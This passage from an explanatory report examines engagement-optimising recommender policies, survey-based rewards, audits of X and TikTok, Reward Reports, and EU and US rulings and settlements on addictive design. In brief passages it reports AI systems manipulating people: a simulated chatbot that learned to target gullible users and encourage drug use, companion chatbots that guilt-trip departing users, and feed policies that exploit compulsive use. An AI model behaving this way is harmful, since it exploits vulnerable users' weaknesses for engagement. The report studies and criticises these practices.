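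Kuaishou and Meta have since tested survey-based ranking on live users. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, describe a one-click question that Kuaishou shows below the video in about 0.5 per cent of views. Users answer it fewer than 2 per cent of the times it appears, which gives less than one answer per 10,000 views. To keep billions of behavioural signals from outweighing these answers, the team gave the answers a separate part of the network and trained the main ranking model to match that part's output.

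Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model, trained on answers to a survey in the feed, that predicts how well a video matches a person's interests. When the model identified a video as a true interest, it was right 63.2 per cent of the time, compared with 48.3 per cent for the company's earlier rules of thumb. Meta now gives videos with a high predicted match a modest boost and moves those with a low one down. In *Retentive Relevance*, another team at the company (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues) asked people whether they expected to come back for similar posts.

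| Live test | Question | Change in feedback | Change in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 7 days, two parts of the service | Satisfied with this video? | "Dissatisfied" answers −0.7% and −1.1% | Watch time +0.6% and +0.5% |
| Meta, over 10 million users | Does it match your interests? | Low ratings −6.8% | Total engagement +5.2% |
| Bakhshi and colleagues, 14 days | Likely to return for more like this? | "Not interested" −2.6% | Sessions per user +0.03% |

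People complained less and used the apps more in all three tests. The most likely explanation is that they got videos they preferred, which is an improvement. The results also show that an operator can listen to its users without losing engagement. But none of the tests shows that surveys restrain a policy when engagement and users' interests conflict.

The teams judged their survey questions by how well the answers matched or predicted engagement, which makes the questions less likely to expose videos that people watched to the end and regretted. Li and colleagues checked that satisfied users also showed above-average engagement with the video, and dissatisfied users below-average engagement. A question that exposed regretted videos would have done badly on this check. Bakhshi and colleagues compared three questions by how much the answers helped to predict whether a person would return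 the next day. Their own question raised the accuracy from 78 to 83 per cent. Asking whether the video was worth the person's time, or asking about interests, brought no significant improvement.

That may make "worth your time" the better question for protecting users. Someone who struggles to stay away from an app can truthfully answer that they are very likely to return, and a reward based on that answer would favour whatever they find hardest to resist. Bakhshi and colleagues caution that their results cover next-day return and a two-week test, and do not establish longer-term value to users.

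These questions also appear while people are still using the feed, and Kuaishou's appears only after at least seven seconds or half the video. The answers may therefore come from what Kleinberg and colleagues call the impulsive self. Asking people the next morning about the whole previous evening would give the reflective self a chance to answer, and would come closer to measuring regret.

Even a good measure of regret changes which option a policy picks only if it has enough weight in the reward. Suppose that a chain of clips keeps people watching for 11 minutes and 60 per cent of them regret it, while a single good video lasts 3 minutes and 10 per cent regret it. If the reward subtracts w minutes for each person who regrets the session, the average score is 11 − 0.6w for the chain and 3 − 0.1w for the video. The chain scores higher if w is less than 16, so an operator that subtracted 10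 minutes for each regretted session would still get a policy that picks the chain.

Predicted survey answers are also rough. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation. Changes to ranking seldom affect users' overall satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect, so a test lasting a week or two is unlikely to show whether a survey-based reward has improved users' lives.

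Surveys give a careless operator a cheap way to find and remove videos that people watch but dislike, as long as the operator keeps a question that lets users rate a video badly even if they watched it for a long time. An operator that manipulates users deliberately can choose a question that compulsive users will answer favourably, or give the answers almost no weight, and still truthfully say that user feedback shapes its recommendations.

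## Auditing policies and disclosing what they optimise

An outsider checking an operator's claim that user feedback shapes its recommendations has to see the discount factor and the reward, including the weight of each part. In the example of calm items and teasers, the reward is always minutes watched, but the policy shows settled users calm items at a discount factor of 0.2 and teasers at 0.9. The outsider also needs behaviour logs to find out whether teasers make people restless, and some measure of what the reward omits, such as sleep or regret, to find out whether that harms them.

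An auditor should also ask how the operator chooses between versions of a policy, because that choice can favour versions whose effects appear slowly, regardless of the discount factor.

### What X's published code leaves out

X, formerly Twitter, published much of the code behind its feed in 2023 and again in 2025. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced decisions back from the finished feed through a release of about 615,000 lines. They found 13 places where those decisions depended on something X had not released, including the weights that rank posts. The default model predicts 15 kinds of engagement, such as likes and replies, and scores each post by a weighted sum of the predictions. All 30 weights in the released code default to zero, and X sets the real values elsewhere, so readers of the code can't tell how much each kind of engagement counts towards a post's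 score.

Changing the missing weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose 10 per cent of viewers would like post A and 0.1 per cent would reply to it, while 2 per cent would like post B and 1 per cent would reply. If likes and replies count equally, A scores 0.101 and B scores 0.03. Documentation from 2023, which Bekavac and Mayer cite, gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. With that weight, A scores 0.127 and B scores 0.29.

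Published code can also mislead. X left old code in the release, including 36 references to settings that no longer exist, so a careless auditor could report a mechanism that X had abandoned. Nor can outsiders confirm that X runs the code it published. Bekavac and Mayer want platforms to disclose the values they use, mark which code is in use, and update each release when the real system changes.

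### Reward Reports

A policy that plans ahead involves further choices, and *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* proposed a standard document, the reward report, for recording them. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) set out the full template in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*. Unlike existing documents for trained models and datasets, a reward report describes what a system optimises and how that changes after launch.

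In a Reward Report, the developer states the planning horizon, every metric in the reward, and any other metric used to tune the system. The developer also lists *oversight metrics*, which it monitors but does not reward, and explains why the reward excludes them. Other entries cover known failures, how often the developer retrains the system, how users can contest its decisions, and what would trigger a review. A changelog records later changes and the reasons for them.

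Kuaishou has already published enough to fill in part of such a report for its retention policy:

| Entry | What Kuaishou has published |
|---|---|
| Goal and horizon | Bring users back sooner, with a discount factor of 0.95 per session |
| Metrics in the reward | Time between sessions, plus watch time and interactions |
| Data | Logs and fresh data from live users |
| Oversight metrics | None on sleep, regret or problematic use |

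An invented example by Gilbert and colleagues shows how the changelog could help. A program controls traffic at a Californian motorway exit. Officials learn that it slows down diesel vehicles, so they add diesel traffic to the oversight metrics. At the next meeting, they note that far fewer diesel vehicles are using the exit, and change nothing. A month later, residents complain about diesel vehicles in their streets, and the officials use the changelog to trace the problem. A similar record at a video company would help to show when the company learned of a harm, and so whether the harm was an accident or misuse.

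Few developers seem to have adopted Reward Reports. Besides the traffic controller, Gilbert and colleagues wrote examples for a game-playing program, the film site MovieLens and BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot from 2022. The MovieLens example is fairly complete because the university researchers who run the site have published its history. It records that the site optimises only one step ahead, and that version 4.0 added popularity to a reward previously based on predicted ratings alone. Meta's team helped with the BlenderBot example, but the company had not disclosed how often it would retrain the chatbot.

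The proposers also planned a workshop to produce more examples, according to the Reward Reports website. Nathan Lambert, one of the proposers, explains in Hugging Face's *Brief introduction to RL documentation* that some of the most influential systems are inside largely unregulated companies, so "the burden of documentation falls on the public". But the public can't document a discount factor that a company hasn't disclosed, and no large platform appears to have published a Reward Report for its own feed.

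### Looking for manipulation in users' behaviour

A Reward Report relies on the operator's honesty. In *Attractor Inversion*, George and colleagues propose looking for signs of manipulation in users' behaviour. They studied the two-square game and the self-control test in which Dezfouli and colleagues had steered players. They modelled the players' choices with networks of only four internal units, which are easier to interpret than the networks in the original experiments.

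For each kind of event, the team calculated a *fixed point*, the preference at which the network would settle if that event kept happening. The fixed point for choosing one square and winning nothing moved from −0.24 in ordinary play to +1.11 under the adversarial program. If these figures are log-odds, as the units elsewhere in the paper suggest, the chance of a given choice rose from about 44 to 75 per cent. George and colleagues found no significant change in the fixed points for wins, so the program seems to have changed mainly how people responded to winning nothing. In the self-control test, the fixed point for "no-go" signals also changed sign.

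The 36 per cent of players who resisted had been close to indifferent at baseline. The correlation between players' baseline fixed points and their susceptibility was −0.60, so baseline behaviour accounted for a little over a third of the variation in susceptibility. That is useful for studying groups but leaves a lot of room for error in predicting any one person's susceptibility.

The proposed audit fits a small network to each user's behaviour log, calculates the fixed point for unrewarded choices, and flags users whose fixed point has moved outside the natural range. That range is hard to establish on a service whose users have all spent years with a learned policy. People also change for other reasons, such as a new job. If the range covers 99 per cent of unmanipulated users, the audit will flag 3 million people on a service that has 300 million users and manipulates none of them.

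Comparing groups would work better. If the groups are large and the audit flags 1 per cent of a random control group but 1.5 per cent of the people under the policy, the policy probably caused the difference. The method would still need testing outside the laboratory, because a feed offers thousands of choices and has no clear equivalent of winning nothing.

An operator could also use the audit to choose its targets. George and colleagues suggest using baseline behaviour to identify people at risk before any manipulation begins. If an operator added the resulting risk score to the state, its policy could learn to use a tactic only on the people it works on. A large company may not need the score, since the simulated chatbot of Williams and colleagues learned to pick out a gullible 2 per cent of users without one. It would still be safer if an outside auditor kept the individual scores and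 gave the operator only group results.

### Which audits could reveal a slow effect

| Method | What the auditor observes | Could it reveal a slow effect on users? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test accounts | What the app shows to simulated users | No, only a slow change in the feed |
| Donated data | Real users' histories and survey answers | It could show a change, but rarely the cause |
| Researcher access under EU law | Data that the company holds | Yes, if it includes long histories or experiments |
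| Long-running control groups | Random groups with and without the policy | Yes, if someone measures more than use |

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,120 test accounts on X for 24 days in November 2024. A language model played one of 14 personas on each account and decided which posts to like and which authors to follow. Accounts with the same persona could differ in the age, gender or location visible to X, which isolated X's response to each. The ranked feed contained more toxic and polarising posts than the chronological one. Changing these attributes had little effect on average, but it did change what X showed some personas.

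This design can't detect preference shifts or effects such as lost sleep in users, because each simulated persona stays fixed. Results also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits with test accounts and found that the overall results had changed significantly. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising and the profiling of minors on TikTok, adds that such audits often simulate oversimplified users.

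Real users can donate their records or install a browser extension, as the Twitter users did for Milli and colleagues. Researchers can then ask the same people about sleep and regret. A donated history might show that someone's late-night viewing doubled over two years, but not whether the policy caused the increase or something else did, such as a divorce. People whose use is out of control may also be less willing to donate.

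The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) entitles vetted researchers to the non-public data they need to study systemic risks on services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. A companion app with a few million users is too small to qualify. The European Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit to the list of covered services in August 2026 (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

How much access researchers will get is uncertain. Bekavac and Mayer note that the DSA's access rule neither names source code nor excludes it. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that because the DSA never defines "data", platforms can interpret it as aggregated datasets they have chosen in advance. Such aggregates could hide serious harm to a small group. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for giving researchers access to data and gave the company six months to carry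 it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

Covered platforms must also publish risk assessments and outside audits. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) observes that these documents are long and hard to understand. The audits can also be shallow. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines how auditors checked whether users could control their recommendations. YouTube's auditors changed the settings and compared the results, while Meta's confirmed that the option was available and easy to reach, but neither check would detect a policy that keeps people up at night.

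Long-running control groups are the best way to find slow effects. Suppose each month under a policy reduces people's sleep by another minute a night, and average sleep varies between people with a standard deviation of an hour. After two weeks the loss is half a minute a night, and detecting it reliably would take about 230,000 people in each group. After two years the loss is 24 minutes, and about 100 people in each group would be enough. A short test can also show the opposite of the long-term effect, as the first month of Facebook's test without quality measures did.

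Morosini and colleagues also regard experiments run by platforms as the strongest evidence of cause, but note that they are rare and happen only if the platform wants them. Under the DSA, researchers could request results from the groups that several platforms already keep on chronological feeds, and survey those groups and ordinary users about sleep, regret and problematic use. The ethical objection to TikTok's control group, which went without a protection, is much weaker for people on chronological feeds, who go without a ranking system built to increase use.

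### Limits on collecting and reusing logs

Regulators could also limit the data that operators train on, but making them delete logs sooner wouldn't reliably stop a policy from planning far ahead. Because of stitching, even a week of logs, which is all that LinkedIn used for its notification policies, can support a plan that lasts for months. Deleting a log also doesn't change any policy already trained on it.

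Deleting logs sooner would prevent a policy from using someone's distant past, such as repeated attempts to delete the app, but it would also destroy the evidence of harm that develops slowly. A better rule might require early deletion of most logs but have an independent body keep a small random sample for audits, with a ban on using it for training.

Excluding minors' data from training would make it harder for a policy to learn what works specifically on 14-year-olds. The policy would still choose videos for them, using what it had learned from adults, unless the operator gave minors a different feed. The operator would also need to identify minors, which may mean collecting more personal data. Auditors should still be able to see minors' records. Without them, TikTok's reviewers could not have found out what the 16-year-old in its control group had watched.

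Offline reinforcement learning makes it easy to reuse a log for a new purpose, as Hong and colleagues did with the cooking games. An operator could take a log it collected to suggest friends and use it to train a policy that increases spending. A restriction on reuse could require a fresh review and a new changelog entry whenever the reward changes. The log doesn't show which rewards an operator has applied to it, so enforcing the restriction would require records of every training run.

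### Trade secrets and privacy

Operators treat ranking weights and experiments as trade secrets, and some secrecy is reasonable. Bekavac and Mayer accept that publishing moderation rules in full would help coordinated groups evade them. Publishing current ranking weights would show spammers which reactions to fake, but an auditor bound to secrecy could see the weights without that risk. Secrecy is harder to justify for the general form of the reward and the discount factor, since Kuaishou has published both for its retention policy and a rival that copied them would still lack Kuaishou's logs.

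The privacy objection is stronger, particularly for logs. A viewing history can reveal someone's illness or sexuality, and a long one may identify them even without a name. X's code can label the political leaning of posts and record how many of each kind a user saw, although the recording is off by default. Yet auditors need individual histories, because averages like Kuaishou's don't show whose use has risen. Researchers could analyse the histories on secure computers and take away only results for large groups.

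Privacy and trade secrecy are weak reasons to withhold the results of a comparison with a control group. Average sleep, regret and spending in two groups of a million people would identify nobody and reveal very little about the model. An operator that has these figures and won't show them to a regulator is mainly protecting its reputation.

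## What courts and regulators require

The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, has used its powers to obtain TikTok's internal documents and data. American courts have begun to order changes to social media apps. Most of the new requirements limit how long people can use an app or let them turn off a feature. Very few concern the reward that a policy learns to maximise.

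### The European findings against TikTok and Meta

Article 34 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to assess the risks that their design creates, including risks to users' wellbeing. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. A platform can therefore break the law by failing to assess the risks, even if nobody can prove that its design harmed a particular user.

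On 6 February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breached the DSA. This is a formal accusation, which the company may answer before any decision. The Commission cited infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *European Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*. It also accused TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as the time minors spend on the app at night. Behaviour logs already record that time, so TikTok could have studied it without collecting new data.

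In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, the European Commission asks TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks and adapt its recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*) and pointed to its time limits, sleep reminders and parental controls, according to the Star Tribune. The Commission considers the existing time controls too easy to dismiss.

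In July the European Commission issued preliminary findings on TikTok's protection of minors, according to Isola's *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026). The third set of findings against the company in 2026, announced on 6 November, deals more closely with the algorithm. It concerns what the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* calls the "rabbit hole effect", in which people who interact with videos about sadness or body image are shown more of them. The system treats repeated watching and liking as "positive signs of interest", according to the Commission, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026).

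Investigators chose to study videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules, because they were concerned about repetition. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that they analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They concluded that TikTok's techniques for varying the feed did not work, that refreshing it helped only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

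The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want instead of implicit signals such as viewing time. Kuaishou got less than one survey answer per 10,000 views, so a recommender that used only explicit answers would have very little data on most people. The obvious solution is to predict the answers from viewing behaviour, so that viewing time is still an input but no longer the goal. That could still be an improvement. But following explicit preferences can be harmful too, since a teenager with an eating disorder may well ask for weight-loss videos.

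One official told journalists that the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". That is reasonable for showing what the feed does, but the tests are much weaker evidence of why. A recommender that only predicts the next view could produce the same rabbit hole as a policy that plans ahead, so the finding is not evidence that TikTok used offline reinforcement learning.

TikTok rejected the November finding as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). If the Commission confirms a breach, it can impose a fine of up to 6 per cent of annual worldwide turnover. Stokel-Walker cites a report that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, hoped for turnover of as much as $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion.

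On 10 July the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta's Instagram and Facebook breached the DSA through the same four features. In *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), it asks Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and to make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". A separate investigation into rabbit holes on both apps continues. Meta disagrees with the July finding, and a spokesperson said it did not accurately reflect the company's steps to protect teenagers, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *European Commission issues preliminary finding*.

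None of these findings is final. In its case against X, the Commission issued a decision about 17 months after its preliminary findings. At that pace, it would decide on the February findings in July 2027, the July findings in December 2027 and the November findings in April 2028, with appeals to follow.

The Commission could lose those appeals. In *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Julian Morgan argues that a regulator can punish a company only if the company could have foreseen what the law required. The DSA does not define addictive design, and its articles do not mention infinite scroll or autoplay. Morgan thinks the Commission should have issued guidelines first, as the DSA allows, and suspects it mainly wants to bargain for voluntary changes.

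A platform could have foreseen that the DSA required it to study compulsive use, because the preamble mentions interfaces that may stimulate behavioural addictions and Article 35 lists changes to recommender systems among the possible remedies. It is less clear that a platform could have foreseen a duty to stop relying on viewing time. The Commission's accusation of poor risk assessment therefore looks easier to defend than its demand for a particular redesign.

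### The Los Angeles and New Mexico verdicts

In the United States, the law has developed mainly through lawsuits. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their platforms. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as KGM, said she became addicted to social media as a child and that this worsened her mental health. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70 per cent, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial.

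KGM's lawyers argued that features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay were designed to keep people using the apps. The damages do not separate the effects of those features from each other or from the recommender's choices, so YouTube's engineers cannot tell from the verdict whether turning off autoplay would have been enough to avoid liability.

In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and both companies appealed in July. The case is the first of more than 20 test trials meant to guide thousands of similar claims, and its influence on them depends heavily on the appeal.

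New Mexico sued Meta under consumer protection law, accusing it of misleading the public about how safe its apps were for children. On 24 March a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed $375 million in penalties, or $5,000 per violation. On 6 August a court added a $567 million order that limits under-18s' accounts to 90 hours a month and requires age verification, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

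A limit of ninety hours a month averages three hours a day, but a teenager could still spend ten hours a day on the apps for nine days. The limit controls total use much better than it prevents the binges that make people lose sleep.

### The settlement that ended the states' trial of Meta

In the largest case, a coalition of states accused Meta of designing features that drive compulsive use by children and teenagers, misleading the public about the risks, and illegally collecting data on children under 13. The trial began in federal court in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. Eight days later, before a verdict, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Texas reached a separate settlement of more than $1 billion.

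The judge approved the main agreement the same day, so its terms are enforceable by court order in the participating states. Meta denies liability, and the agreement sets no precedent elsewhere. It covers these features for users under 18:

| Feature | What Meta must do |
|---|---|
| Daily use | Stop access after two hours across its apps, unless a parent allows more |
| Night use | Block access from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the block |
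| Notifications | Mute most of them from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours |
| Breaks | Interrupt use after 60 and 90 minutes in a day, with a notice after 15 minutes without a break |
| Feed | Offer a chronological feed of accounts the user follows |
| Autoplay | Let users turn it off, and let parents keep it off |
| Likes and filters | Hide like counts by default and ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery |

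According to PPC Land, the agreement requires the breaks and the optional feed by late December 2026 and general compliance by late February 2027. If Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept equivalent limits, the daily limit will fall to one hour per app and the night block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

In *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the California Attorney General describes the optional chronological feed as one without an algorithm aimed at keeping teenagers endlessly scrolling. The personalised feed remains the default. Meta must offer a choice between the two feeds within ten days of identifying a new teen account and every 90 days after that, and may not preselect either answer. A parent can also choose the chronological feed for a supervised teenager, which may matter more than the prompts.

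One term applies more directly to the recommender, requiring Meta to maintain measures that interrupt repeated exposure to subjects that are acceptable in a single post but potentially harmful in volume, such as personal weight loss or experience of mental distress. This resembles the protection that TikTok withheld from its control group. A company can add such a filter after the recommender has scored the videos, without changing the reward.

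The time limit affects how much reward a policy can get. If a teenager would otherwise watch clips for three hours, a policy rewarded for minutes watched gains nothing from making the third hour harder to resist, because the app will be closed. Retraining the policy on logs from accounts with the limit might remove that behaviour. The limit doesn't change the reward for keeping someone watching if they normally stop after 40 minutes.

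The agreement also leaves a gap, because videos of at least 22 minutes do not count towards the two hours. Suppose a teenager has 20 minutes left and would gladly watch for another 45. A policy rewarded for watch time could get 20 minutes from clips alone, or 45 from a 25-minute video followed by 20 minutes of clips. Meta is not allowed to suggest long videos once the limit is reached, but a policy could learn to show them earlier. That might not be a bad result, since it may be easier to stop after one complete video than after a run of clips.

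An independent auditor will have access to relevant systems, raw data and internal documents, and must publish summaries of its reports. The audit is meant to check whether Meta has carried out the agreement. Since the agreement leaves Meta free to choose what its recommender maximises, the auditor may have little reason to ask about the discount factor or the reward.

Meta, Snap, YouTube and TikTok settled the first school district's claim, brought by Breathitt County in Kentucky, before a trial due in June (Claims Journal, 2026). TikTok later settled with Alabama. EU officials told Martin that this agreement "does not go as deep" into TikTok's recommender as their own case. Settlements bring changes sooner than years of appeals would, but they give courts fewer chances to decide whether training a recommender for engagement is itself unlawful.

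### Rules that reach the algorithm

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

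The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI covers distortion of behaviour that is either the objective or the effect of a system, so an operator could break it without planning the harm. The word "purposefully" in the text makes this less certain, and lawyers disagree about whose purpose counts. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give the example of a game that studies individual children's behaviour and creates unpredictable, personalised rewards to encourage compulsive play. A policy trained offline on players' logs could fit that description closely.

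The ban is harder to apply to an ordinary video feed. Losing 40 minutes a night may not count as significant harm, and compulsive use is not on the list of vulnerabilities. The ban looks better suited to a chatbot that learns to encourage a vulnerable user's drug use, as in the simulation by Williams and colleagues.

The EU is considering more specific rules in the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026. The act would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials told Martin that their TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. The act would also set a minimum age of 15 for independent social media accounts and limit parent-controlled accounts for younger teenagers to an hour a day. It needs the support of the European Parliament and member states to become law (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set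 to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*).

The draft KIDS Act has more than 40 articles, and its design duties also cover online games and AI chatbots, although most news coverage focused on the age limit, according to Dreyer's *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*. A separate Digital Fairness Act, expected to deal with many of the same design practices, was still forthcoming in September, according to Galissaire's *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* (2026). Adults have more to gain from the Digital Fairness Act, because the KIDS Act protects only minors.

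China's regulations on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, ban providers from setting up algorithmic models that induce users to become addicted or spend excessively. Providers must also let people switch off personalised recommendations, and some must register their algorithms with the government.

As written, the Chinese rule against inducing addiction is closer to a ban on harmful training than anything in the American cases, but it has not stopped Chinese companies from rewarding policies for bringing people back. Kuaishou published its retention policy in 2023 and the AURO system in 2025, both after the rule took effect. Neither paper shows a breach, because more frequent use is not necessarily addiction. But the rule does little unless someone measures problematic use, and Kuaishou's published tests don't measure it.

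California and New York passed laws in 2024 that require parental consent before a platform gives a minor an "addictive feed". Both laws define this, with exceptions, as a feed that selects or orders posts using information about the user or their device. In September 2025 a federal appeals court rejected most of an industry challenge to California's law but blocked a provision on like counts. California's age-checking requirements are due to begin in January 2027. New York's restrictions take effect 180 days after the attorney general issues final rules, and her office published proposed rules in September 2025.

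These laws restrict the user information in a policy's state but not its reward. That should make it harder to target an individual's weaknesses, but a policy can be harmful without any information about the individual. In the worked example of calm items and teasers, showing everyone teasers yields more reward in the long run than showing everyone calm items, so a policy that could not distinguish between users would still show teasers. Meta's settlement avoids this problem in its optional feed by specifying both which accounts the posts come from and that they appear in chronological order.

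The first laws on companion chatbots mainly require warnings. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, imposes similar duties and also requires operators to remind users they know are minors to take a break at least every three hours. Neither law specifically bans chatbots from guilt-tripping users who say goodbye, a tactic that De Freitas and colleagues documented.

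An earlier draft of SB 243 would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a companion chatbot from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging greater engagement. Legislators removed this clause before passing the bill. The clause would have applied to the chatbot's behaviour, so a company that used conversation length as a training reward might have had to change that reward to comply.

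### Free speech, immunity and causation

American companies argue that choosing what to show people is a form of editing, which the First Amendment protects. The US Supreme Court accepted much of this argument in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where it treated a platform's enforcement of its own content standards as expression. But it left open whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are also expression.

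A policy trained only to maximise minutes watched is close to that second kind of feed. A company that tells a program to find whatever keeps people watching has expressed no view about cooking or politics. Real recommenders mix both kinds of choice, since they usually apply content rules as well as predictions of engagement. A law aimed at the reward may therefore be easier to defend than one aimed at particular subjects, such as videos about sadness.

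On 5 August 2026, a federal judge in California ruled against Meta and TikTok that minors' algorithmic feeds are not protected speech, according to PPC Land. Companies can also agree in a settlement to restrictions that a legislature may be unable to impose. Meta, for example, agreed to hide like counts from teenagers less than a year after the appeals court blocked California's like-count provision.

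Companies also invoke Section 230 as a defence. Under this 1996 law, a platform is not treated as the publisher of what its users post. They argue that a feed harms people only through its videos, which other people made. The states reply that they are suing over the platforms' own design. In April 2026 Massachusetts' highest court accepted that distinction and ruled that Section 230 does not bar the state's design claims against Meta. In June a federal court refused to dismiss the multistate case before trial, as the California Attorney General announced in *Ahead of Meta Trial, Attorney General Bonta Secures Critical Win* (2026).

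The distinction is clear for a notification at 2 a.m., which can wake someone whatever it contains. It is less clear for a recommender, whose output consists entirely of other people's posts. A claim about the reward might be stronger than one about particular recommendations, because the company itself decided to maximise viewing time, without reference to any post.

The two defences also conflict. If ranking is the company's own expression, it is harder to argue that a lawsuit over ranking concerns only what others said. A federal appeals court used this reasoning against TikTok in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case about TikTok recommending videos of a dangerous challenge to a ten-year-old girl. The ruling does not bind every other court.

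The strongest objection, at least in personal injury claims, is that causation is hard to prove. But the law doesn't require a single cause. In California, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant's negligence was a substantial factor in the harm, and the Los Angeles jury in KGM's case held two companies responsible. Meta responded to the verdict by saying that teenagers' mental health is complex and cannot be linked to a single app, which is a fair description of the research.

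A verdict about one person is weak evidence about everyone else. Proving that a learned policy caused an injury that ordinary ranking would have avoided would be even harder. The plaintiff would need to know what ordinary ranking would have shown them and how they would have responded. A company's randomised tests could help estimate the policy's average effect, but probably couldn't establish whether it caused one teenager's illness.

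Regulators can win some cases without proving that TikTok's feed made a particular person ill. The Commission has to show that TikTok assessed and reduced a risk inadequately, and a state can base a consumer protection claim on misleading statements about safety. Because these cases don't require proof of individual illness, winning them would not establish how much harm the feed has done.

### Interface rules and the training objective

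The rules differ in which part of a policy's decision problem they affect:

| Rule | Status | What it could change for a policy |
|---|---|---|
| DSA finding on TikTok's rabbit holes | Preliminary | The signals it uses, and possibly its reward |
| DSA finding on Instagram and Facebook | Preliminary | Its reward, if "less engagement-oriented" includes training |
| KIDS Act | Proposed | Its signals or reward, for children |
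| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force | Any part that produces prohibited manipulation |
| China's recommendation rules | In force | Any part that induces addiction or excessive spending |
| California and New York feed laws | Passed in 2024 | The personal data in its state, for minors |
| New Mexico order | Issued August 2026 | The total time it can gain from a minor |
| Meta's settlement with the states | In force, with changes due in stages | The time and notifications available to it, for minors |

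The European demands come closest to regulating the reward, but their wording leaves room for evasion. If the KIDS Act became law, a platform could give minutes watched 99 per cent of the weight in its reward and a survey score out of five the other 1 per cent. An 11-minute chain of clips rated 1 would then score 10.9, while a good three-minute video rated 5 would score 3.02. The policy would still choose the clips, although the platform would no longer rely *solely* on engagement.

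Banning viewing time altogether as a reward would have a different weakness, because a platform could still train its policy to bring people back sooner. Kuaishou's main reward, for example, is the time between sessions. A rule would need to cover returns, notifications opened and messages sent, as well as viewing time, and set a minimum weight for what users say they want.

Rules about outcomes do not have to list every signal. A regulator could require a platform to show, in a randomised comparison, that a new policy does not increase problematic use or reduce minors' sleep. The platform could then use any reward that produced a passing policy. This would suit learned policies, because their designers may not know which tactics they will learn. But it would require much larger and longer tests than platforms usually run on a new product.

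Any rule on training also has to cover how a company chooses between trained policies. A platform could train ten policies on survey answers alone, test them on users, and release the one that produced the most viewing time. The company would still be selecting for engagement, even though none of the policies had it in their reward.
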